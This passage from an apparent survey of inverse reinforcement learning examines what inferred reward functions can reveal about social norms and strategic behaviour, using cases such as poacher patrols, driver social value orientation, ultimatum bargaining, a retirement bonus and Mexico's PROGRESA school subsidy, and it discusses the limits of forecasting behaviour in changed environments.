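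### When each choice depends on the others

Rules between people raise a further problem, because what is best for one person depends on what the others do. A Markov game extends the Markov decision process to several decision makers. Each has their own reward function, and their combined actions determine the next state. Researchers usually assume that the players are in equilibrium, meaning that each responds well to how the others behave.

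The side of the road on which people drive is a simple case. Suppose two drivers meet, and each gains 4 units more from choosing the same side than from choosing different sides, but neither cares which side it is. Under softmax choice, there is one equilibrium in which everyone keeps left 97.9% of the time and another in which everyone keeps right 97.9% of the time. In the first, a researcher who studied one driver and ignored the others would infer that the driver values keeping left 3.8 units more than keeping right. Even a researcher who knew the true rewards could not tell from them which side people would use.

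Fear of punishment can also look like a preference. Suppose that a person counts the effort of carrying litter to a bin as a loss of 3 units, and the reproaches she gets from strangers for dropping it as a loss of 5 units on average. Using the bin is better by 2 units, so she does it 88% of the time. If the researcher leaves out the reproaches, he infers that she values tidiness at 5 units, because someone who did value it that much and feared nobody would behave in the same way. With no onlookers, however, she would use the bin only 5% of the time, while the person who values tidiness would still use it 88% of the time.

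Records of people's behaviour may contain few signs of a fear of punishment. When the threat of punishment works well, people seldom break a norm, so researchers seldom see anyone punished.

### What a fixed record of a game leaves open

*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, by Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), examines how much an observer can learn from games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds by softmax choice. One of its examples is a ranger service that wants to know what poachers value in order to plan better patrols.

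Suppose rangers patrol the north of a park on half of all days and never patrol the south, and a poacher hunts equally often in both. The north may have more animals, which adds 2 units to its value for him, while meeting a patrol subtracts 4. Or the two areas may be equally good and he may not mind patrols. Both explanations predict an even split, so watching him for longer under the same patrols can't distinguish them. If the rangers patrol the north on 90% of days, the first explanation predicts that he hunts there 17% of the time, and the second still predicts 50%.

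Bergerault and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity can make good planning impossible in some games. If the leader in one of these games never changes its policy, no method can guarantee a better than 50% chance of finding a plan close to the best one, no matter how much data it has.

Their remedy is for the leader to vary its policy, choosing at each step the one whose response should be most informative. After enough initial observations, the loss from planning with the inferred reward shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of further responses, so quadrupling the responses about halves the loss. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case.

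The guarantee assumes that the researcher knows which features matter to the follower and how noisy the follower's choices are. It also assumes that the follower responds to the leader's actual policy, but real poachers might take months to notice a new patrol pattern. The proofs cover single decisions, not sequences in which one choice affects the next. In a simulated anti-poaching task, the method matched or beat the alternatives, but the researchers did not test it on human behaviour.

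Related work gives conditions for inferring rewards in competitive games. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) states when the players' choices identify a single reward, and its method returns a set of possible rewards when they do not. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) shows when both the reward and the amount of noise can be inferred, assuming that the overall size of the reward is fixed.

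These results matter for the study of norms because a community with a stable norm is like a park with a fixed patrol. The community's records may not show what people would do if others stopped following or enforcing the norm.

### Leaders and followers among mice

*MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied multi-agent IRL to five pairs of mice that had to go to the same place to get a reward. In each pair, one mouse came to lead and the other to follow. The method gives each mouse its own reward function and averages over what the other mouse is likely to do. It assumes that each mouse's expectations about its partner match how the partner behaves.

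The inferred reward for leader mice depended mainly on their own position, while the inferred reward for followers depended more on being close to their partner. At one short distance, the difference between the two roles had a p-value of 0.026, which is modest evidence from five pairs. It doesn't show that followers enjoy company, because the mice were rewarded only when they reached the same place, so staying close was a way to get the reward. The fitted reward function included only the two positions and the distance between them, with no separate term for the reward the mice received.

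Zhang and colleagues claim only to recover a reward that is compatible with the behaviour, not the one true reward. In simulated games with continuous movement, where they knew the true rewards, the correlation between inferred and true rewards ranged from 0.34 to 0.83 depending on the game and the player's role.

### Concern for others on the road

Psychologists use social value orientation to describe how a person weighs her own reward against someone else's. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, estimated it from driving. They express it as an angle $\varphi$, and assume that a driver maximises

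$$\cos(\varphi)\,r_{\text{self}} + \sin(\varphi)\,r_{\text{other}}.$$

A selfish driver has an angle $\varphi$ of 0°, a prosocial driver, who weighs both rewards equally, has an angle of 45°, and a purely altruistic driver has an angle of 90°. A competitive driver, at −45°, gains from the other's loss. Suppose that letting a car merge lowers a driver's reward by 1 unit and raises the other driver's by 3. She should let it in if $3\sin\varphi$ exceeds $\cos\varphi$, which is true for angles between about 18° and 90°.

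The researchers used IRL to learn the drivers' basic rewards, then calculated how two drivers would move in equilibrium for each possible angle. They chose the angle whose predicted path best matched the real one as their estimate, and updated it as the drivers moved. They tested the method on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101.

Modelling driving as a game between selfish drivers reduced the squared error in predicted position by 5% compared with a model that treated each driver separately. Using the best fixed angle reduced it by 18%, and updating the angle reduced it by 25%. The published claim of a 25% improvement therefore includes the benefit of modelling the interaction at all. Updating the angle reduced the squared error by about 20% compared with the game between selfish drivers, or the typical error in distance by about 11%.

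The better predictions support including the angle, but they don't show that it measures concern for others. The method keeps adjusting the angle, so the angle can also reflect other changes in how someone drives. For example, Schwarting and colleagues found that merging drivers were more competitive than the others, but a merging driver may be in more of a hurry because her lane is about to end. Suppose she accelerates hard to get in front of another car, leaving that driver 1 unit worse off. If the researchers think she also loses 0.5 units, she looks competitive. But a selfish driver would do the same if getting in before the lane ends gained her 2 units that the researchers overlooked.

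Psychologists also measure social value orientation by asking people to divide money between themselves and someone else. Comparing drivers' answers with their estimated angles would test more directly whether the angle reflects a lasting trait or the situation on the road.

### Bargaining in four countries

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, here $100, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Roth and colleagues (1991) found that offers were highest in the United States and Yugoslavia, lower in Japan and lowest in Israel. Nouri, Georgila and Traum (2012), in *A Cultural Decision-Making Model for Negotiation based on Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether players in these countries had different goals or just faced different expectations.

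The researchers applied IRL to simulated players rather than to the choices of individual people. The simulated players' offers and responses matched the distributions published for the first and last rounds, and the researchers filled in three middle rounds by interpolation. They then inferred a reward function for each country and role, trained new players on it, and measured how far the new players' choices differed from the original distribution. A score of 0 would mean a perfect match.

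| Country | Proposers: wealth only | Proposers: IRL | Responders: wealth only | Responders: IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 19.82 | 2.84 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Japan | 4.86 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Israel | 16.11 | 1.29 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Yugoslavia | 3.49 | 1.73 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

Nouri and colleagues conclude that people care about more than their own wealth and that goals differ between cultures. In most cases, the reward inferred from a country's data matched that country's data best, but the Japanese reward for proposers matched the Israeli data better than the Israeli reward did.

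The comparison is biased towards IRL. The wealth model has one goal, while the IRL model has at least 363 weights for proposers, because it pairs each of 33 features with each of 11 possible offers. One of those features, a gain of at least zero, is always true, so its weights can reward a particular offer whatever the outcome. The IRL model could therefore learn that Americans like offering $50, which only restates their behaviour. The wealth model also picks a single best offer in each situation, so it can miss the spread of human offers even if people want only money. A softmax version, which gives every offer some probability, would have been a fairer baseline.

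Generous offers can also come from fear of rejection. Suppose two players are splitting $100, and responders in one country accept an offer of $40 nine times out of ten and an offer of $20 half the time. A selfish proposer expects to keep $54 with the first offer and $40 with the second, so she offers $40. If responders in another country accept $20 nine times out of ten, a proposer with the same goal offers $20 there, because she expects to keep $72. Nouri and colleagues trained each wealth model against responders from the right country, which allows for this difference. But a poor fit for that model still doesn't show which other goals people have.

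### Simulated populations

An agent-based model simulates a population by giving many artificial people their own goals or habits and letting them interact. IRL could supply the goals, so that the agents adapt when conditions change. In *Culture-specific models of negotiation for virtual characters*, Nouri, Georgila and Traum (2014) considered both learned weights for such agents and weights they set by hand from research on national cultures.

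A mistake about one person's motive can lead to much larger errors when a whole population is simulated. Suppose every agent uses the bin 88% of the time, as in the litter example, and the reproach they expect for littering is proportional to the share of people who use the bin. A festival temporarily reduces that share to 50%. If the agents value tidiness, they return to 88% as soon as the festival ends. If they fear reproach, too few people are left to enforce the norm, and use of the bin keeps falling to about 7% if each agent responds to the latest share. Both motives explain the behaviour before the festival equally well, so matching ordinary behaviour is weak evidence that a simulated society is realistic.

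### Norms and regularities

A social norm is a pattern of behaviour that people follow partly because they expect others to follow it too, and often because they expect disapproval if they don't. The studies described here provide good evidence of regularities in behaviour, but very little evidence that IRL has recovered a norm. To show that, they would have to distinguish norm-following from other explanations that predict the same ordinary behaviour.

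The table continues the litter example with four explanations. The last column adds 4 units of effort by moving the bin further away.

| Why she uses the bin | Usual conditions | Nobody watching | Everyone else litters | Bin further away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values tidiness | 88% | 88% | 88% | 12% |
| Fears reproach | 88% | 5% | 5% | 12% |
| Wants to do what others do | 88% | 88% | 0% | 12% |
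| Follows a rule but forgets it 12% of the time | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% |

None of the applications described here varied these conditions and then checked the inferred motive. The motorway and bargaining studies used records of ordinary behaviour. The onion-sharing experiment varied the partner's behaviour, but only after the round the researchers used to fit their reward functions. Recording the same people with and without onlookers, and at several distances from a bin, would separate fear, rules and private tastes. Separating a taste for tidiness from a wish to conform would also require changing what everyone else does.

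## Predictions tested after the environment changed

The main reason to infer a reward instead of copying behaviour is to predict what people will do in new circumstances. A change in conditions tests whether the inferred reward can do this, and it can also help to show whether people are motivated by tidiness or by fear of reproach. Such a test needs records from before and after the change, and the forecast may use only the earlier ones. The best examples come from economists who use dynamic discrete choice or closely related methods.

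### A temporary offer to retire

In 1982 a large American firm offered its older office workers an unexpected bonus of three to twelve months' salary if they retired that year. In *Three Models of Retirement*, Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise (1992) fitted several models to the 1980 decisions of 993 men aged 50 or over and used them to forecast how many of the 800 men still at the firm would leave in 1982.

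In the models' reward function, a year of work at wage $Y$ is worth $Y^\gamma$ and a year of retirement with benefits $B$ is worth $(kB)^\gamma$, apart from random components. Here $k$ is how much more a dollar is worth to someone who doesn't have to work for it. The researchers estimated $k$, $\gamma$ and the discount factor.

They also compared two models of how men look ahead. In the option value model, a man picks the retirement age that looks best today and keeps working if that age is in the future. In the dynamic programming model, he also takes into account that he can change his mind later. Suppose working next year will turn out to be worth either 0 or 10, with equal chances, and retiring then will be worth 5. Next year is then worth 5 in the option value model, because working and retiring both average 5. It is worth 7.5 in the dynamic programming model, because he will work if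 work turns out to be worth 10 and retire if it doesn't. One version of the dynamic programming model uses softmax choice, as maximum-entropy IRL does, and another draws the hidden components from a normal distribution.

The competing models were probit models, which estimate the chance of leaving directly from measures such as age, pay and pension, without inferring a reward. They are the closest equivalent here to a copied policy. The table shows how far each model's predicted departures by age differed from the real ones, measured by a chi-square score (lower is better).

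| Model | Misfit in 1980, used for fitting | Misfit in 1982, with the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Probit, option value and age | 35.5 | 108.2 |
| Probit, pay and benefits one year ahead | 28.2 | 67.5 |
| Option value | 53.5 | 37.5 |
| Dynamic programming, softmax | 38.2 | 33.5 |
| Dynamic programming, normal | 40.7 | 25.0 |

The one-year-ahead probit fitted the 1980 departures best, but its forecast for 1982 was much worse than those of the models with a reward function. It greatly overestimated the response to the bonus. Lumsdaine and colleagues attribute this to the omission of everything beyond the next year. The probit that included age predicted almost no response, because age had explained most of the 1980 pattern and was not changed by the bonus.

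The better forecasts were still fairly inaccurate. By the usual standard for 17 age groups, a score above about 28 indicates more error than chance would explain, and only the normal version scored below that. The next table shows the option value forecast for some of these ages.

| Age | Left in 1981 | Left in 1982, with the offer | Forecast for 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 6.6% | 4.3% | 16.2% |
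| 58 | 3.6% | 17.5% | 29.9% |
| 60 | 11.3% | 42.5% | 42.4% |
| 62 | 28.1% | 56.6% | 49.8% |
| 64 | 36.7% | 71.4% | 44.5% |

The forecast was almost exact for men aged 60, but too high for younger men and too low for older ones. The model also predicted that 35% of the men aged 65 would leave in 1980, but 85% did. Lumsdaine and colleagues suggest that retiring at 65 has an appeal unrelated to pay or benefits. This appeal could come from a social norm, which a reward function based only on money leaves out.

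The firm's records also don't show whether the men who left took another job, so the inferred value of retirement may include wages earned elsewhere. A forecast for a time when such jobs were scarce could then be wrong.

In a follow-up, *Pension Plan Provisions and Retirement* (1992), the same researchers found essentially no difference between men's and women's retirement behaviour. The option value and dynamic programming models again gave similar results and predicted the response to a temporary offer rather well.

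### A school subsidy in Mexico

The pension offer changed an existing scheme. Forecasting the response to a payment that nobody in the data has received is a harder test. Todd and Wolpin attempted this in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (2003) with PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that paid poor families to keep their children in school. The figures here come from that version of the paper. The final version appeared in 2006 as *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*.

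The Mexican government tested the programme in 506 rural villages and chose 320 of them at random to receive payments from autumn 1998. Families received from 70 pesos a month for a child in the third grade to 255 for a girl in the ninth. Together with some other aid, the payments came to about a quarter of an average family's income. Todd and Wolpin fitted their model to data from the villages without payments and from the other villages before payments began. In the model, a couple decides each year whether to have another child and whether each child aged 6 to 15 goes to school, works (from age 12) or stays at home.

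School attendance had no price in these data, but it cost families the wages their children could have earned. Suppose a family has 12,000 pesos a year without its child's earnings, the child could earn 7,000, and the programme pays 2,000 for attendance. The family would have 14,000 pesos with the child in school or 19,000 with the child at work. A family with no subsidy, an income of 14,000 and a possible child wage of 5,000 faces the same choice. Researchers can therefore use families with different incomes and child wages to predict how a subsidy would work before anyone has received one.

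This reasoning assumes that families respond to a peso of school subsidy as they do to a peso of wages, and the forecast will be off if they don't. Todd and Wolpin could not relax this assumption without using data from subsidised families. They also assumed that living far from a city changes what a child can earn but not how much parents value having the child at home.

The table compares the forecast rise in attendance with the rise in the trial, both in percentage points. The researchers made each forecast for three groups of families. They measured the rise in the trial in three ways: as the difference between the two sets of villages, as the change over time, and as the difference between the two sets in their change over time.

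| Children | Forecast rise | Measured rise |
|---|---|---|
| Girls aged 12–15 | 6.4 to 10.1 | 7.9 to 11.5 |
| Boys aged 12–15 | 7.7 to 10.8 | 3.1 to 6.8 |
| Girls aged 12–15, behind in school | 8.2 to 10.7 | 12.7 to 14.5 |
| Boys aged 12–15, behind in school | 10.6 to 11.8 | 4.0 to 7.4 |
| Girls aged 13–15, behind but past grade 6 | 16.2 to 25.9 | 7.1 to 21.2 |
| Boys aged 13–15, behind but past grade 6 | 13.7 to 19.0 | 0.8 to 5.7 |

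Todd and Wolpin conclude that their forecast was accurate, though better for girls than for boys. A model that copied the behaviour of unsubsidised families would have predicted no rise, so the inferred preferences clearly improved the forecast for girls. For boys, the forecast was roughly twice the measured effect. For older boys who had finished grade 6 but fallen behind, it was several times too large.

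### How demanding the Mexican test was

The model looks most accurate when judged by total attendance, partly because two errors cancelled out. In the subsidised villages in 1998, it predicted that 74.9% of girls and 77.1% of boys aged 12 to 15 would attend, and 74.4% and 76.3% did. In the unsubsidised villages that year, it predicted 68.8% attendance for boys when the true figure was 72.5%. The model therefore underestimated boys' attendance without the subsidy and overestimated how much the subsidy raised it.

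Each forecast in the table is the model's predicted attendance with the subsidy minus families' real attendance without it, so the forecasts contain the same cancelling errors. When Todd and Wolpin compare the model's predictions with and without the subsidy, the predicted rise in attendance is about 11 or 12 points for both sexes. That is near the top of the measured range for girls and well above it for boys.

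The measured effects are uncertain because the sample included only landless families, with just a few hundred children of each sex in this age group. If each child's attendance is treated as independent, the simplest comparison between villages gives a 95% range of about −1 to 17 points for girls and −4 to 12 for boys. The model's prediction of 11 or 12 points is at the upper end of the boys' range, so the error could be partly chance. Todd and Wolpin also note that the measured effect for boys was larger, and similar to that for girls, when families with land were included. But many wrong models would also have made predictions within ranges this wide.

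Setting aside the subsidised families when fitting the model has critics too. *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out* describes the method as intuitively appealing but "not well grounded". Keeping part of a trial out of the fitting discards information that could have improved the estimates. But researchers who fit a model to all the data can adjust it until it reproduces the trial, and then have nothing left to test it on. Holding data out gives less protection against this if the researchers already know the trial's result. Others had reported PROGRESA's effects on enrolment by 2000, before Todd and Wolpin finished their model. Nothing suggests that Todd and Wolpin tuned their model to match, but a forecast published before the trial would have ruled that out.

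### Forecasts beyond the trial

Todd and Wolpin also simulated untried programmes. They predicted that paying only for grades 6 to 9, at 1.43 times the original rates, would cost about the same per family and raise the gain in schooling by about a quarter. The trial gives this prediction limited support, because the proposal shifts money towards children who have nearly finished or already finished primary school, and the model's worst errors were for children past grade 6.

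Long-range forecasts have a similar weakness. When the researchers simulated families from the date of marriage, the model predicted that 19.8% of girls would finish grade 9 without the subsidy and 25.8% with it. But 30.6% of girls aged 16 to 20 in eligible households had already finished it in 1997, before the programme began. The predicted gain of six points could still be right, but the model's starting level was almost 11 points too low.

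A village trial also can't show what happens when a national programme takes many children out of work. Employers might then raise children's wages, which would tempt some families to send their children back to work. Todd and Wolpin calculate that if children's wages rose by 25%, girls would keep 85% of the gain in schooling and boys 69%.

The Danish car-tax study used preferences inferred under a high tax to forecast the effects of other rates. These forecasts are untested, since Rawat and Rust report no later outcome to compare them with. They explain that methods without inferred preferences can make such forecasts only where past policy varied enough, which Denmark's car tax had not. The study is therefore most useful in the situations where its forecasts are hardest to check. If Denmark did adopt the proposed taxes, its accounts could be used to check whether revenue rose and emissions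 fell, but not whether most citizens were better off, because that depends on the inferred preferences themselves.

### Other tests, including failures

Economists have run few tests like the Mexican one. Todd and Wolpin (2023), in their survey *The Best of Both Worlds*, trace the design to a 1985 study by David Wise. Wise fitted a model of housing demand to families who had not been offered a rent subsidy, then compared its forecast with how families who had been offered one responded. As far as Todd and Wolpin know, nobody used the approach again until their own study two decades later.

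Their Mexican paper also reports a mixed result from a 1997 study by Keane and Wolpin, who modelled young American men's choice of occupation up to age 26 and forecast their later careers. The model predicted white-collar employment better than a model without inferred preferences, but blue-collar employment worse. A version in which the men ignored the future gave implausible forecasts. This was a weaker test than predicting the effect of a new subsidy, because the rules stayed the same as the men grew older.

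### Transfer between simulated environments

Machine-learning researchers usually use "transfer" differently, to mean inferring a reward in one environment and using it to train a program in another. Fu and colleagues did this in 2018 with the simulated ant that lost the use of two legs. The ant learned to crawl, which shows that the reward still described the task after the body changed. But the test measured how well the retrained ant moved, not whether it moved as the original demonstrator would have with two legs disabled, so it doesn't show that the reward predicts anyone's behaviour.

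The theorem also requires deterministic transitions and a reward that depends only on the state. A family's decision about school meets neither condition, because a child may fail the year and the subsidy depends on what the family does.

Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drop both conditions, allowing uncertain transitions and rewards that depend on actions. The new environment can differ in its transition probabilities, its discount factor and the amount of noise in choices. They assume instead that the demonstrator follows softmax choice, that the reward is exactly the same in both environments, and that the researcher can use an anchor to fix the part of the reward that the demonstrator's choices don't determine.

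The obvious two-stage method is to estimate the reward from the old environment, then treat it as known and calculate the best policy in the new one. Any error in the first stage carries over into the second. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together, so that the new environment influences which errors in the reward estimate matter most. They prove that this removes the leading effect of one kind of error. Near the right answer, halving that error halves its effect on the two-stage result but cuts its effect on the joint result to roughly a quarter. Both methods are still subject to other errors, including those from having few records of how the new environment works.

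The joint method also needs records from the old environment that cover the situations people will reach in the new one. If a road closure sends drivers down streets they never used before, the old trips contain little information about those streets.

Neither procedure corrects a wrong anchor. Hao and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, both give the same answer. Given the wrong anchor from the closed-road example, the joint method would reach the same wrong forecast, with less random error. Hao and colleagues tested their method in a simulator of sepsis treatment, where they could set the reward. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether real doctors' rewards stay the same from one hospital to another.

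### People observed in both environments

None of the IRL studies described in detail so far inferred a reward from people's behaviour under one set of rules and then tested whether it predicted their behaviour under another. The onion-sharing study came close, but no people took part in its donation task. Rawat and Rust say that rewards inferred from readers of serialised fiction predicted a treatment group's behaviour in a field experiment, which would be such a test, but they give no figures.

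In the closest published comparison, which used Kim and colleagues' road-crossing and driving games, direct copying predicted people's actions on new maps and traffic scenarios better than any model with an inferred reward. New maps are a mild change because cars and collisions work as before, so a copied policy should still work. The result still shows that IRL doesn't always predict better in a new setting.

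The successful forecasts for pensions and schooling used small reward functions based mainly on money, in settings where pay or benefits already varied between people. They provide little direct evidence that a neural-network reward learned from clicks or GPS records would also predict behaviour after the environment changes, because such a reward may partly reflect features of the old environment.

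### What a passed test leaves open

A correct forecast is evidence against only those reward functions that predicted something else. Suppose a commuter takes the faster of two routes on 80% of trips, and that route also uses less fuel. She may dislike only the travel time or only the fuel use. Roadworks then exactly reverse both differences, and her use of that route falls to 20%, as both explanations predict. A policy copied from her earlier choices fails this test because it still predicts 80%, but the result doesn't show which of the two reward functions is correct.

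After the roadworks end, the price of petrol doubles. If she dislikes only the travel time, she will go back to taking the fast route on 80% of mornings. If she dislikes using fuel because of its cost, she will take it on 94%. Her choices during the roadworks give no reason to prefer either forecast.

The retirement models show the same problem with real data. The softmax and normal versions of dynamic programming both predicted a large response to the 1982 offer, but their estimates of how much men value the future differ widely. In the softmax version, the discount factor is 0.62 a year, so a payment five years away is valued at 9% of its amount. In the normal version, the discount factor is 0.92, and the same payment is valued at 64%.

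Lumsdaine and colleagues then used the models to forecast the effect of a different change, in which the government stops paying Social Security pensions before age 65. The table shows the predicted share of 62-year-olds who would leave the firm in a year.

| Model | Misfit on the 1982 offer | Pensions available from 62 | Pensions available from 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option value | 37.5 | 26.2% | 21.8% |
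| Dynamic programming, softmax | 33.5 | 26.9% | 17.7% |
| Dynamic programming, normal | 25.0 | 24.1% | 20.5% |

The softmax version predicts a fall of 9.2 points, more than twice the fall predicted by either of the others. The normal version predicted the response to the 1982 offer most accurately, which is some reason to prefer its forecast. But that offer was a bonus available for one year, while this change would delay a regular income by up to three years, so men's response to it depends much more on how they value the future.

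The choice of data matters even more than the choice of model. Lumsdaine and colleagues refitted the normal version without the firm's own pension, which many earlier studies had left out for lack of data. The predicted share fell from 29.1% to 8.1%, a drop of 21 points instead of 3.6, although the men and the behavioural model were the same.
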